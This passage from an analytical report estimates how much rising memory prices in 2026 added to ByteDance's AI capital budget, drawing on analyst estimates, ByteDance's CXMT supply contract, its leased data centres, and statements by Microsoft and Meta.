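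The actual split may have been more even. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, put revenue from servers with GPUs at $87.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 53% of the total. The rest includes servers with other kinds of AI chip, and higher memory prices had already raised the price of ordinary servers.

### Newer AI systems hold much more memory

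The cost of an AI server bought in 2027 will depend more on memory prices than the DGX H100's did. Morgan Stanley estimated in May 2026 that a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack would cost a large cloud provider $7,803,148, including $2,001,600 for memory, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. The current GB300 rack costs about $4 million. Memory costs 435% more in the new rack, which implies about $374,000 in the current one, so memory's share of the rack's cost rises from 9% to 26%.

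Much of that increase comes from putting more memory in each rack. A GB200 rack, the GB300's predecessor, holds 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X and almost no flash storage, whereas the new rack was to have 54 terabytes and about $1 million worth of flash. Price alone has a much smaller effect. At $8 a gigabyte, 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X cost $136,000, so doubling the price would add only about 3% to the cost of a $4 million rack.

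Accounts of the $2 million differ on whether it includes HBM. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* treats it as the combined cost of HBM4 and LPDDR5X. But the same estimate puts the rack's GPUs at almost $4 million, which matches 72 GPUs at the $55,000 each that Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to charge. Since a GPU comes with its HBM attached, that figure almost certainly includes the HBM, and the 26% excludes it.

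### Why memory's share of component costs is larger

Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the parts of each chip they design, then multiplied by the number of chips made each quarter. It divided the parts into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), logic dies (the silicon that does the calculating), advanced packaging that joins the two, and auxiliary items such as power delivery. Spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

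It is fairly certain that memory's share rose. Allowing only for uncertainty about the cost of HBM, the share was 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end. The two ranges overlap only if HBM's cost is at one extreme and every other component's cost is at the opposite extreme. But the data stop before the steep price rises of 2026 and cover only the memory inside the accelerator, so they do not measure the price surge that ByteDance's planners faced.

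A cloud provider spends less than 63% of an accelerator's price on memory, because the price also covers the designer's research, other costs and profit. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives an estimated component cost of $38,902 for a Vera Rubin Superchip, a board with two GPUs and one CPU. Memory accounts for $24,297 of that, or 62%. According to Morgan Stanley, Nvidia plans to charge $55,000 for each GPU and $5,000 for the CPU, or $115,000 in total. The memory cost is about 21% of that price. If Nvidia charges separately for the LPDDR5X modules, the buyer pays more in total and memory's share is lower still.

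The designer then decides how much of a rise in memory costs to pass on to the buyer. If the Superchip's memory became 10% more expensive, Nvidia would pay about $2,400 more. Passing on exactly that amount would raise the Superchip's price by 2%, but keeping the same percentage profit margin would raise it by 6%. Nvidia could also absorb the whole increase, since it has a lot of profit to draw on. In 2023, Patel and Wong estimated its gross profit on a $270,000 DGX H100 at almost $190,000.

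Some of the highest published shares for memory may be shares of component value rather than of the whole budget. Zafar, in *Aletheia Warns HBM Prices Will Double in 2027*, reports a forecast by the research firm Aletheia that memory will exceed 70% of the "content value" of AI hardware in 2027, up from the mid-40s in 2025. That phrase normally refers to the value of the parts, and a data centre budget covers much more than parts.

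### Estimates of memory's share of capital expenditure

The published estimates for cloud providers' whole budgets look like four opinions, but Deloitte took its figures from SemiAnalysis.

| Firm | Date | 2026 | 2027 | Companies | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | February to April 2026 | About 30% | Higher | Large cloud providers, not named | Its own model of memory supply, demand and prices |
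| Deloitte | Mid-2026 | About 30% | About 36% | Large cloud providers, not named | Cites SemiAnalysis |
| TrendForce | 25 August 2026 | 47% | 68% | Major cloud providers, not named | DRAM plus NAND; calculation not published |
| J.P. Morgan | 2026 | 52% | 73% | Cloud providers, not named | Known only second-hand |

In late February, SemiAnalysis first put memory at 30% of all capital spending, according to *SemiAnalysis：在英伟达系统中的内存支出占比到2026年底将超过30%，并在2027年超过40%*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Many clients doubted the figure because memory was only ten-odd per cent of the cost of a server's parts, and capital spending also includes buildings. SemiAnalysis answered in May that DRAM, NAND and HBM together would exceed 30% of spending on Nvidia systems by the end of 2026 and 40% in 2027. Castellano (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Is Right About Memory. AI Economics Will Decide the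 Winners*, gives the firm's figure for two years earlier as 10–15%.

That reply only partly answers the objection, because spending on Nvidia systems is just one part of total capital expenditure. Buildings and power equipment contain almost no memory, so they lower memory's share of the total. General-purpose servers raise it, and the clients may have overlooked how much memory those servers contain.

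Bajarin's figures offer some support for 30%. In February he estimated the memory in large cloud providers' servers at $140–160 billion a year. Deloitte (2026) expects these companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2026, over double what they had planned in January. The January plans therefore came to roughly $500 billion, and memory would have been 28–32% of that if Bajarin and Deloitte counted the same companies.

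Deloitte's 30% and 36% should not count as further confirmation, since its footnote for them cites a SemiAnalysis post from April. Deloitte's other estimate, that memory makes up about a quarter of the cost of parts in high-end AI racks, comes from press reports of the Morgan Stanley figures. The source for J.P. Morgan's estimate is *The Memory Feedback Loop* (pequityresearch, 2026), an investment newsletter that quotes the two percentages without the calculation behind them.

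The gap between SemiAnalysis's 30% and TrendForce's 47% probably has several causes, and the easiest to check is when each estimate was made. In January 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported an analyst consensus that Samsung's revenue per bit of conventional DRAM would rise 116% that year. In early April, SemiAnalysis still expected DRAM prices to "more than double". By late August, TrendForce expected server DRAM to end the year at nearly four times its starting price. If other spending stayed the same, the memory bill would have to roughly double to go from 30% of the budget to 47%. Higher price forecasts could explain much of that increase. SemiAnalysis acknowledged in May that prices had risen faster than it expected.

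Estimates could also differ a lot depending on whether a firm counts HBM at the memory maker's price or includes the chip designer's markup. On the Superchip's figures, spreading that markup evenly over the parts would triple the apparent cost of memory. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Model* describes a system that starts from factory output and the prices makers charge, and uses a separate model of accelerator shipments for HBM. This suggests that the 30% uses the maker's price. TrendForce's calculation probably does too, because it refers to contract prices, but neither firm has published enough detail to confirm this.

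None of the firms has said whether it counts memory when a cloud provider orders it or when the finished server arrives. Memory makers sell HBM to Nvidia months before Nvidia delivers a system, and cloud providers stockpile RDIMMs for servers they have yet to build. When spending is growing fast, dividing a year's memory purchases by that year's capital expenditure overstates memory's share, because some of those purchases belong to the next year's larger budget.

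### Could memory take 68% of spending in 2027?

TrendForce's forecast implies that cloud providers' combined spending on everything except memory will fall by about 9% in 2027. If their total spending in 2026 is 100, memory accounts for 47 and everything else for 53. TrendForce expects the total to grow by 50%, to 150. With a 68% share, memory would account for 102, leaving 48 for processors, networks, cooling, power equipment and buildings.

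A fall is hard to reconcile with other forecasts. TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026), published three weeks earlier, predicted that in 2027 cloud providers would extend their investment to liquid cooling, faster connections and power infrastructure. Gartner (2026) expects non-memory chip revenue to grow 20% in 2027, to $864.4 billion, although that figure covers every kind of buyer. Nvidia was also preparing to charge more.

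The memory figure is more plausible than the total. For memory spending to grow from 47 to 102 while the supply of server DRAM and HBM grows by 27%, as TrendForce expects, the average price would have to rise by about 71%. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts put conventional DRAM prices about 45% higher on average in 2027 than in 2026, and it expects HBM prices to rise by 70–140%, so a 71% average rise is possible. The assumption that total spending grows by only 50% is weaker, because it requires spending on everything else to shrink. If that spending grew by 20% instead, the total would have to grow by about 66%, and memory's share would be 62%. TrendForce itself suggests that cloud providers may have to raise their budgets again or fit less memory in each system.

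World memory sales provide another check on the 47% and 68% figures. TrendForce expects nine large cloud providers, including ByteDance, to spend more than $886.7 billion in 2026 and about $1.3 trillion in 2027. The two percentages may cover a different group of companies, since TrendForce gave slightly different growth rates for the two groups. If the groups are the same, the nine companies would spend about $417 billion on memory in 2026 and $884 billion in 2027. Gartner forecasts world memory revenue of $837.3 billion and $1,075.5 billion for those years, so the nine companies' share of all memory sales would rise from 50% to 82%.

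The jump is less extreme using TrendForce's own forecast. In May, it expected DRAM revenue alone to reach $903.3 billion in 2027. Gartner's growth rates imply NAND revenue of about $280 billion in 2026. If NAND revenue stayed at that level in 2027, the nine companies would account for about 75% of combined DRAM and NAND revenue. All other buyers, including phone, PC and car makers and other data centre operators, would share the remaining quarter.

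Construction costs also suggest that 68% is too high as a forecast of the share cloud providers will actually spend on memory. Deloitte, citing Epoch AI, puts servers at about 60% of the estimated $38 billion needed to build a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so memory could not reach 68% of the cost even if the servers contained nothing else. The comparison is rough, because the title of the Epoch article refers to the total cost of ownership, which normally includes running costs, and because higher memory prices would increase the servers' share. But cloud providers would still have to pay for the buildings.

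TrendForce's 47% for 2026 is more plausible. It would mean that the nine companies' purchases make up about half of world memory revenue, in a year when HBM and RDIMMs make up 51% of the DRAM industry's output in bits. That is still high, since other companies buy servers too. But five North American companies account for nearly 90% of the nine's spending, so even an accurate average would mostly describe them. The share of ByteDance's budget that goes on memory could be quite different.

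## What ByteDance buys, and how exposed it is to memory prices

ByteDance negotiates directly with memory makers, so part of its budget rises almost as soon as contract prices do. Its one known memory contract, with the Chinese maker CXMT, costs roughly 5% of the May budget per year. The rest of its memory spending is harder to estimate, because much of the memory is built into AI accelerators or sits in data centres that other companies own.

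The table shows how higher memory prices would affect ByteDance's costs for each main type of purchase. ByteDance has not disclosed its own arrangements, so the table is based on how buyers usually pay for these products.

| Purchase | Who buys the memory | How a price rise reaches ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips for use in China | Nvidia buys the HBM; ByteDance or its server maker buys the DRAM and SSDs | Quickly for DRAM and SSDs; for HBM, when Nvidia raises its prices |
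| Nvidia chips in leased data centres abroad | The operator | Through rent, outside capex |
| Chinese accelerators | The chip designer buys the HBM | When the designer raises its prices |
| ByteDance's own processors | ByteDance or a manufacturing partner | Directly, at the next contract |
| General-purpose servers | ByteDance or its server maker | Within a quarter or so |

### Nvidia chips at home and abroad

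China's government was blocking imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect its young chip industry, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). ByteDance still could not import the chips when the May budget became public, but it may have set money aside in case the government lifted the block.

ByteDance's planned test order of 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 servers with eight GPUs each. If every server held two terabytes of DRAM, as Nvidia's DGX H100 does, the DRAM for the order would cost about $20 million at the 2023 price of $4 a gigabyte and $72 million at $14. The higher price would add about $51 million to an order whose chips cost $400 million, even if Nvidia did not raise its chip prices.

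Outside China, companies such as ByteDance lease computing capacity from foreign operators that own and run the Nvidia-equipped sites, according to TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), reports that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud providers. This rent, including any memory costs built into it, normally falls outside capex.

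Nvidia's share of ByteDance's budget may shrink further in 2027. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) relays a Reuters report that ByteDance plans to spend more on its own processors and on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, after the US tightened its restrictions again. The companies had not decided the amounts by early December.

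### Chinese accelerators, Qualcomm and ByteDance's own chips

As ByteDance shifted more of its budget to Chinese chips, it bought tens of thousands of AI processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a small Shanghai designer, according to two people who spoke to the *South China Morning Post*. Liu (2026) reported in June that ByteDance got a favourable price and was talking to several other designers. A small supplier that wants a well-known customer may absorb some of its memory costs, so higher HBM prices would not necessarily have raised the price ByteDance paid.

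Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, but its output is limited. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. SMIC, which manufactures the Ascend, produced many faulty chips and devoted a fairly small part of its capacity to it. ByteDance had to compete with other Chinese buyers for these chips, which may have limited how much of its budget it could move to Huawei.

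Much less is known about a reported order with the US chip designer Qualcomm. *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, links to an earlier story with a headline about ByteDance's plans to buy Qualcomm AI chips and raise its capital expenditure to $70 billion. The $70 billion figure became public after the May budget of 200 billion yuan, so that budget may not include the order.

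The effect on ByteDance's memory bill would depend on the product. Qualcomm's AI200 accelerator card, for example, can carry 768 gigabytes of low-power LPDDR memory and uses no HBM. At $10 a gigabyte, roughly the open-market price SemiAnalysis expected in the second quarter, the memory on a full card would cost about $7,700. Because LPDDR prices rose much more than HBM prices in 2026, a buyer of these cards would be more exposed to that year's increases than a buyer of H200s.

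A company that designs its own accelerator must obtain the HBM for it, directly or through a partner, and so takes on the risk that Nvidia otherwise bears. ByteDance's plans for its own chips appear to be large. It is reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year by 2030 on substrates, the bases that connect chips to circuit boards (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*). That figure is hard to believe for substrates alone, because a substrate is only one part of a processor and the December plan set aside 85 billion yuan for all processors. The figure may include other components or be an upper limit. It also concerns 2030, and there is no public figure for what ByteDance's own chips cost it in 2026.

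### How export controls raise the cost of HBM

In December 2024 the US government restricted exports of HBM to China, including HBM that foreign factories make with American technology. The restriction applies to memory sold on its own. HBM attached to a processor comes under the rules for that processor, so a Chinese company with permission to import an H200 would get the chip's HBM legally and at a price based on what Nvidia pays.

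Chinese chip designers don't have that option. Some obtain foreign HBM through indirect channels, where it typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay, according to people cited by TrendForce. The firm says these costs directly raise the price of finished accelerator cards.

Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a Chinese chip had the same cost structure and its designer paid three times the normal price for HBM, its components would cost about 2.3 times as much (37 + 3 × 63 = 226, compared with 100). Many Chinese accelerators use less HBM or older kinds, so the actual increase may be smaller.

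However, a price that stays high does not explain a budget increase. The restrictions were a year old when ByteDance drew up its December plan, and its planners presumably knew what Chinese accelerators cost. The extra cost of HBM can account for part of the rise to 200 billion yuan if that cost grew between December and May, or if ByteDance replaced planned Nvidia purchases with Chinese chips that cost more for the same computing power. In the second case, the cause would be the switch to Chinese chips, even though memory made those chips expensive.

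Chinese-made HBM was not yet a substitute for foreign HBM. Reuters, citing five people, reported in July 2026 that CXMT remained two generations behind its foreign rivals. TrendForce relays an account that CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, one generation behind the newest kind, and plans to expand it significantly in 2027. The accounts may differ because TrendForce's covers what CXMT can produce in small batches, while Reuters' covers what it can sell in quantity. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are reportedly still testing CXMT's HBM3E. Huawei says its Ascend 950 series will use HBM of its own design, but it has not disclosed who makes the memory or where.

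### General-purpose servers and storage

General-purpose servers are probably ByteDance's purchase most exposed to memory prices, but there is no public count of them. The company needs them for Douyin, TikTok and Toutiao, and for its cloud service, Volcano Engine. If 10 billion yuan of the December plan was for servers like the one Patel and Wong priced in 2023, the same machines would cost nearly 20 billion yuan with DRAM at $14 a gigabyte.

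It is unclear how many of these servers the budget covers. Feng and the *Financial Times* both described it as AI infrastructure spending. That would include CPU servers that run searches or code for an AI agent, but perhaps not those that store and deliver videos. If ByteDance pays for ordinary servers from a separate budget, higher memory prices may have cost it a great deal without adding much to the 200 billion yuan.

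There is better evidence that ByteDance buys memory separately from the machines that use it. SMM's *Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance Turn to Domestic Suppliers* (2026) relays a March 2026 report by The Information that the three companies were negotiating to buy more DRAM and NAND flash from two Chinese makers. The three companies had also asked Samsung and SK hynix for more in the preceding months. ByteDance was therefore looking for more memory during the steepest part of the price rise, two months before the *South China Morning Post* reported the larger budget.

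### The CXMT contract

In July 2026 ByteDance signed a five-year supply agreement worth more than $7 billion with ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment.

A $7 billion contract spread evenly over five years comes to $1.4 billion a year. At the exchange rate Reuters used, that is about 9.5 billion yuan, or 4.7% of the 200 billion yuan May budget. The contract covered at most half of 2026, and half a year's share would be 4.7 billion yuan, or 2.4% of that budget. However, deliveries probably did not follow an even schedule, and an advance payment could have brought more of the cost into 2026.

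Samsung's price for a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module was roughly $1,240, according to the same report. At that price, $1.4 billion would buy about 1.1 million modules, enough for about 70,000 servers with one terabyte of memory each. CXMT was charging more than Samsung for comparable modules, so ByteDance would get somewhat fewer modules.

The CXMT contract covers only part of ByteDance's memory. CXMT makes DRAM, so it would not supply the flash in ByteDance's SSDs, and the HBM inside Nvidia's accelerators comes from other makers. ByteDance has also sought DRAM from Samsung and SK hynix, and some of its servers may arrive with memory already fitted. SemiAnalysis estimates that memory takes about 30% of large cloud providers' capital expenditure. If that share applied to ByteDance, it would spend 60 billion yuan a year on memory, more than six times the annual value of the CXMT contract. ByteDance's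 true share could be quite different.

The people who described the agreement gave no price, volume or list of products. The $7 billion could be a sum ByteDance has promised to spend, in which case higher prices would mean fewer chips. It could also be the value of a fixed volume at July's prices, and ByteDance's payments might then rise or fall with the market. China Money Network's *China's Cxmt Secures $3 Billion Memory Supply Deal with Tencent* (2026) describes price bands and advance payments as normal in such contracts, but it summarises another outlet's story about a different customer. A price band agreed in July would limit further increases but would not reverse those of the previous nine months.

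Tencent had signed a similar contract in June. It was worth more than 20 billion yuan over three to five years, or between 4 and 7 billion yuan a year, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT wins 20 billion yuan memory supply deal with Tencent*. ByteDance's contract is larger, but an average quarter of it would equal about 2% of CXMT's third-quarter revenue, which was 118.7 billion yuan according to Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* Such a small share gives ByteDance little power to demand a discount.

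### What Chinese cloud providers paid

Contract prices are private, so there is only indirect evidence on whether Chinese cloud providers paid more than American ones. In January 2026 TrendForce wrote that US cloud providers were locking in capacity and "forcing other buyers to accept higher prices". It did not name any Chinese company, but ByteDance would be one of those other buyers.

Buying from a Chinese maker was no cheaper either. By July, Chinese memory was no longer the cheaper alternative that foreign executives had long considered it, six people told Reuters. In June, memory vendors at Computex, a trade show in Taipei, had said that CXMT's DDR5 cost about as much as its rivals' products (Mujtaba, 2026, *CXMT's 'Cheap' DDR5 Is a Myth, Memory Vendors Tell us at Computex*). Reuters, however, found that CXMT's server modules cost more than Samsung's. The vendors may have been talking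 about PC memory, which would explain the difference.

CXMT repeatedly raised its prices, and even Huawei could not get relief. Several other Chinese companies complained to the industry ministry, blaming the increases for delays to new products. Chinese authorities asked CXMT and YMTC, the country's main flash maker, to serve domestic customers first. That would help ByteDance obtain memory, but it would not lower the price.

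Alibaba and Tencent had raised their cloud prices by March as hardware became more expensive, according to Caixin Global (2026). Chinese cloud providers therefore faced higher costs well before ByteDance's May budget, though this does not show whether they paid more for memory than their American competitors.

*Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance reportedly seek 10-year DRAM deals* (Wang, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the three companies were still asking Samsung and SK hynix for long-term server DRAM contracts, some running to 2035. The usual term is three to five years. *阿里、腾讯、字节跳动寻求签署DRAM长期合同，中国云巨头加速锁定芯片供应* (龙) relays a South Korean newspaper report that the American companies had acted sooner. Samsung had signed contracts with five large data centre customers, which industry sources identified as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. People in the industry expected five-year contracts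 with global technology companies to cover 70–80% of the memory that Samsung and SK hynix planned to make in 2027.

ByteDance therefore probably had no multi-year contract with the two South Korean makers when prices jumped, or at least none that covered its needs. It may have had an annual one, since Chinese cloud providers were negotiating annual agreements in January. American buyers also had limited protection then. Memory makers were still negotiating long-term agreements with key customers at the end of March, when TrendForce published its second-quarter forecast. A late start on multi-year contracts may have cost ByteDance little in the first half of 2026, but it would matter more from the second half, when price ceilings spread and customers without them bore most of the increase.

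### Leased data centres

ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data centre capacity and rents nearly all of it, according to Everlyn and colleagues. They put the national total at more than 24 gigawatts, so ByteDance's share would be about 5 gigawatts. 凤凰网's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combine leased sites with their own, while Huawei builds almost all of its data centres in China itself.

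The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's records of more than 1,000 facilities, which identify each building's tenants. ByteDance publishes no figures that could confirm it, and Everlyn and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but other reports support the finding that ByteDance mostly rents. It reportedly signed a 500-megawatt deal with the data centre operator VNET in 2026, and in September it was discussing another 5 to 6 gigawatts with local providers in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. ByteDance is also building its own $614 million data centre in Datong, in northern China, but the cost, about 4 billion yuan, would be only 2% of the May budget even if it were all paid in one year.

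Rent is a running cost, so ByteDance's capex should exclude most of the buildings and power equipment it uses. Servers, and the memory in them, would then make up a larger share of its capex than at a company that builds its own data centres. This is an inference from ByteDance's use of rented data centres.

Suppose a company's capex is 100, with 30 going to memory, 25 to buildings and power equipment, and 45 to everything else. If it leases its sites instead, its capex falls to 75 and memory's share rises from 30% to 40%, although it buys the same memory.

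The difference is probably smaller in China, where construction is cheap. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in Ulanqab whose first phase cost a fifth as much as it would have in the United States. At that ratio, the company in the example would spend 5 instead of 25 on buildings and power equipment, and memory would be 37.5% of its capex. Leasing would then raise that share by only 2.5 percentage points. Low construction costs and leasing both suggest that memory makes up a larger share of ByteDance's capex than of an American company's, but most of that difference would also apply to Chinese companies that build their own data centers.

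Chinese companies can rent servers as well as buildings, and renting servers would have the opposite effect on memory's share of capex. Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026) describes a contract worth up to 15 billion yuan, under which a supplier will buy and install high-performance servers for an unnamed client over five years. It was the supplier's third contract of more than 10 billion yuan in two months. If ByteDance gets some of its servers this way, the supplier pays for the memory and ByteDance pays a service fee, so memory could be a smaller share of ByteDance's capex than its use of leased buildings suggests.

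## What other companies said memory added to their budgets

Higher component prices account for about 13% of Microsoft's planned capital expenditure for 2026 and added roughly 4–8% to Meta's plan. Executives at both companies cited these higher prices on the record on 29 April, ten days before Feng's article about ByteDance. Listed companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors, so their statements are stronger evidence than a remark from one unnamed person. But both companies referred to components in general and gave no separate figure for memory.

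The table lists their announcements for 2026 and one by Alphabet, Google's parent company. The changes are calculated from the announced totals, using the midpoint where a company gave a range.

| Announcement | Planned 2026 capex | Change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 29 April | about $190 billion | – | Includes about $25 billion from higher component prices |
| Microsoft, 29 July | about $175 billion | –$15 billion | New accounting for leases |
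| Microsoft, 28 October | about $170 billion | –$5 billion | Late deliveries in July–September |
| Meta, 29 April | $125–145 billion | +$10 billion | Component prices and, to a lesser extent, data centre costs |
| Meta, 29 July | $130–145 billion | +$2.5 billion | None given |
| Meta, 21 October | $135–145 billion | +$2.5 billion | None reported |
| Alphabet, July | $195–205 billion | +$15 billion | Faster investment in AI |

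### Microsoft's $25 billion

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, gave the $190 billion and $25 billion figures on a call with analysts. Both cover calendar year 2026, according to the transcript (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so a forecast for it would have covered a different part of the memory price rise.

Hood did not say which earlier prices she was comparing with when she gave the $25 billion figure. She could have meant the prices Microsoft paid in 2025 or those in an earlier draft of its 2026 plan. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026) put the $190 billion at 61% above the year before, which implies spending of about $118 billion in 2025 and an increase of $72 billion. If Hood was comparing with 2025 prices, higher component prices account for about 35% of that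 increase, and the other $47 billion is for more or better equipment and buildings. If she was comparing with a plan that already included some price rises, the full effect of price rises since 2025 was larger than $25 billion.

Analysts had expected Microsoft to spend $154.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Without higher component prices, Microsoft's forecast would still have been $165 billion, about $10 billion more than analysts expected, so those prices explain only part of the difference.

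Hood's forecast for April–June has a clearer baseline, the $31.9 billion in capital expenditure for January–March. She expected spending to rise to more than $40 billion and said that component prices accounted for roughly $5 billion of the increase. Microsoft spent $41 billion. If her estimate was right, component prices accounted for about 55% of the $9.1 billion increase.

If higher prices added nothing in January–March and $5 billion in April–June, the remaining $20 billion of the year's price effect would fall in the second half. The April forecast implied spending of about $118 billion in that half, so higher prices would account for 17% of it, compared with 12% in April–June. That fits DRAM contract prices, which were far higher in the second half than in the first quarter.

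Hood said the price effect was greater for short-lived assets. These are mainly GPUs and CPUs, and they made up roughly two thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Two thirds of $190 billion is about $127 billion. If the whole $25 billion fell on that equipment, the same equipment would have cost about $102 billion at the old prices, an average price rise of about 25%. The worked example for a company buying mostly AI servers gave a slightly larger rise of 31%.

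Hood's figure also suggests that the average price of Microsoft's memory rose much less than the price of conventional DRAM, which rose threefold. If memory is about 30% of the budget, as SemiAnalysis estimates for large cloud providers, Microsoft's memory bill would be $57 billion. Subtracting the whole $25 billion leaves $32 billion at the old prices, so the average price would have risen by about 78%. HBM probably held the average down, since its contract prices fell in 2026. Hood's baseline may also have already included part of the increase in DRAM prices.

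Some of the $25 billion may be unrelated to memory. On the same call, Hood blamed memory prices for a weaker PC market but used the broader word "component" when discussing data centre costs. SiliconANGLE attributed the $25 billion to "memory chips and other components", which is a reasonable reading, though Hood had not mentioned memory at that point. CPUs were also scarce in the second quarter and may have become more expensive.

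### Why Microsoft's forecast fell to $175 billion

On 29 July Microsoft (2026) lowered its capital expenditure forecast for the calendar year to about $175 billion without changing what it planned to build or buy. From the start of July, the company assumed that its data centres and offices would last 25 years instead of 15, so fewer of its leases counted as finance leases. Accountants use that term for a lease that covers most of a building's useful life, and they treat it much like a purchase. Microsoft includes finance leases in capital expenditure but leaves out operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent.

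A 15-year lease, for example, covers all of a 15-year building life but only 60% of a 25-year one. Companies often use 75% as the cutoff, so the same contract could move from capital expenditure to rent without changing what Microsoft paid. Fortune (2026) and CFO Dive explained the change correctly. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* described the forecast as "unchanged at about $175 billion", which could make readers think Microsoft had never forecast $190 billion.

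Cheaper memory therefore did not contribute to the $15 billion fall. But the accounting change raises the share that the $25 billion represents, from 13.2% of $190 billion to 14.3% of $175 billion.

By late October, Hood expected annual spending of about $170 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in July–September after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Hood said outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late. The quarter's shortfall was about as large as the cut to the annual forecast, so late deliveries probably explain that cut too.

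### Meta's "lesser extent"

On 29 April, Meta (2026) raised its spending forecast to $125–145 billion, from the $115–135 billion it had given in January. It attributed the increase to higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent", extra data centre costs to prepare capacity for future years.

Both ends of the range rose by $10 billion, moving the midpoint from $125 billion to $135 billion. If component prices and data centre costs together explain the increase, and data centre costs are the smaller cause, then component prices account for more than $5 billion of it, and possibly almost all. Dividing $5–10 billion by the old midpoint gives the 4–8% figure.

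Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more direct in Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), saying of the increase that "most of that is due to higher component costs, particularly memory pricing". By saying "most", he ruled out the possibility, left open by the written statement, that several smaller causes Meta did not name together outweighed component prices.

Memory could account for less than half of the increase. "Particularly" makes memory the most important component but doesn't give its share. If components made up 60% of the $10 billion and memory made up 60% of the component part, memory would account for $3.6 billion, or 36% of the increase, and Zuckerberg's statement would still be accurate. Even so, his statement is the strongest on memory of those by large cloud providers described here, because he named memory and ranked the wider group of costs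 it belongs to.

The $10 billion upper limit is also uncertain. Zuckerberg said Meta was trying to get more from its investments, partly by using more than a gigawatt of its own chips. If Meta saved money elsewhere or put off some purchases, higher component prices cost it more than the net increase shows.

Meta spent $72.2 billion in 2025, according to *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast* (Gerut, 2026). The midpoint of its new 2026 forecast is $62.8 billion higher, and the $5–10 billion price effect is only 8–16% of that increase. But the January forecast presumably already allowed for some price rises, since TrendForce was predicting a steep increase by then, so the April revision covers only the rises Meta had not foreseen.

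Some of the cost of more expensive memory may also fall outside the 2026 forecast. Multi-year cloud deals and agreements to buy infrastructure added $107 billion to Meta's contractual commitments in the first quarter. Higher prices in those contracts could raise Meta's later budgets, or its running costs where it rents computing power.

Meta raised the bottom of its range twice more, to $130 billion in July (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026) and to $135 billion in October (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). The prepared remarks in July did not mention component prices as a reason. The top stayed at $145 billion, so Meta was probably just becoming more certain of its spending. It had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, which left $49–59 billion for the last three months. Even the lower figure would be about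 40% more than it spent in July–September, and memory prices were then at their highest of the year.

### Alphabet, Amazon and the Chinese companies

In July Alphabet raised its 2026 spending forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. CFO Dive attributed the increase to faster investment in AI infrastructure and did not mention component prices. But the article was about Microsoft and covered Alphabet only briefly, so Alphabet may have given other reasons too.

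The midpoint of Alphabet's range rose by $15 billion, or 8%, the same percentage as Meta's increase in April. The two increases have different reported causes, so the size of an increase is a poor guide to how much of it comes from prices. The timing also makes higher prices a less likely explanation for Alphabet's increase, because DRAM prices were rising much more slowly by July.

Herrera reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together were expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Based on their October forecasts, Microsoft and Meta account for about $310 billion of that, so their statements about prices cover less than half of the four companies' spending. Their percentages may not apply to Amazon or Alphabet, which may have different supply contracts and buy different equipment.

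Alibaba and Tencent are closer to ByteDance in what they can buy and from whom. Their cloud price increases earlier in the year reflected higher hardware costs, but cloud prices also depend on demand and profit margins, so the increases can't be used to calculate what percentage memory added to their budgets.

### Why the percentages differ

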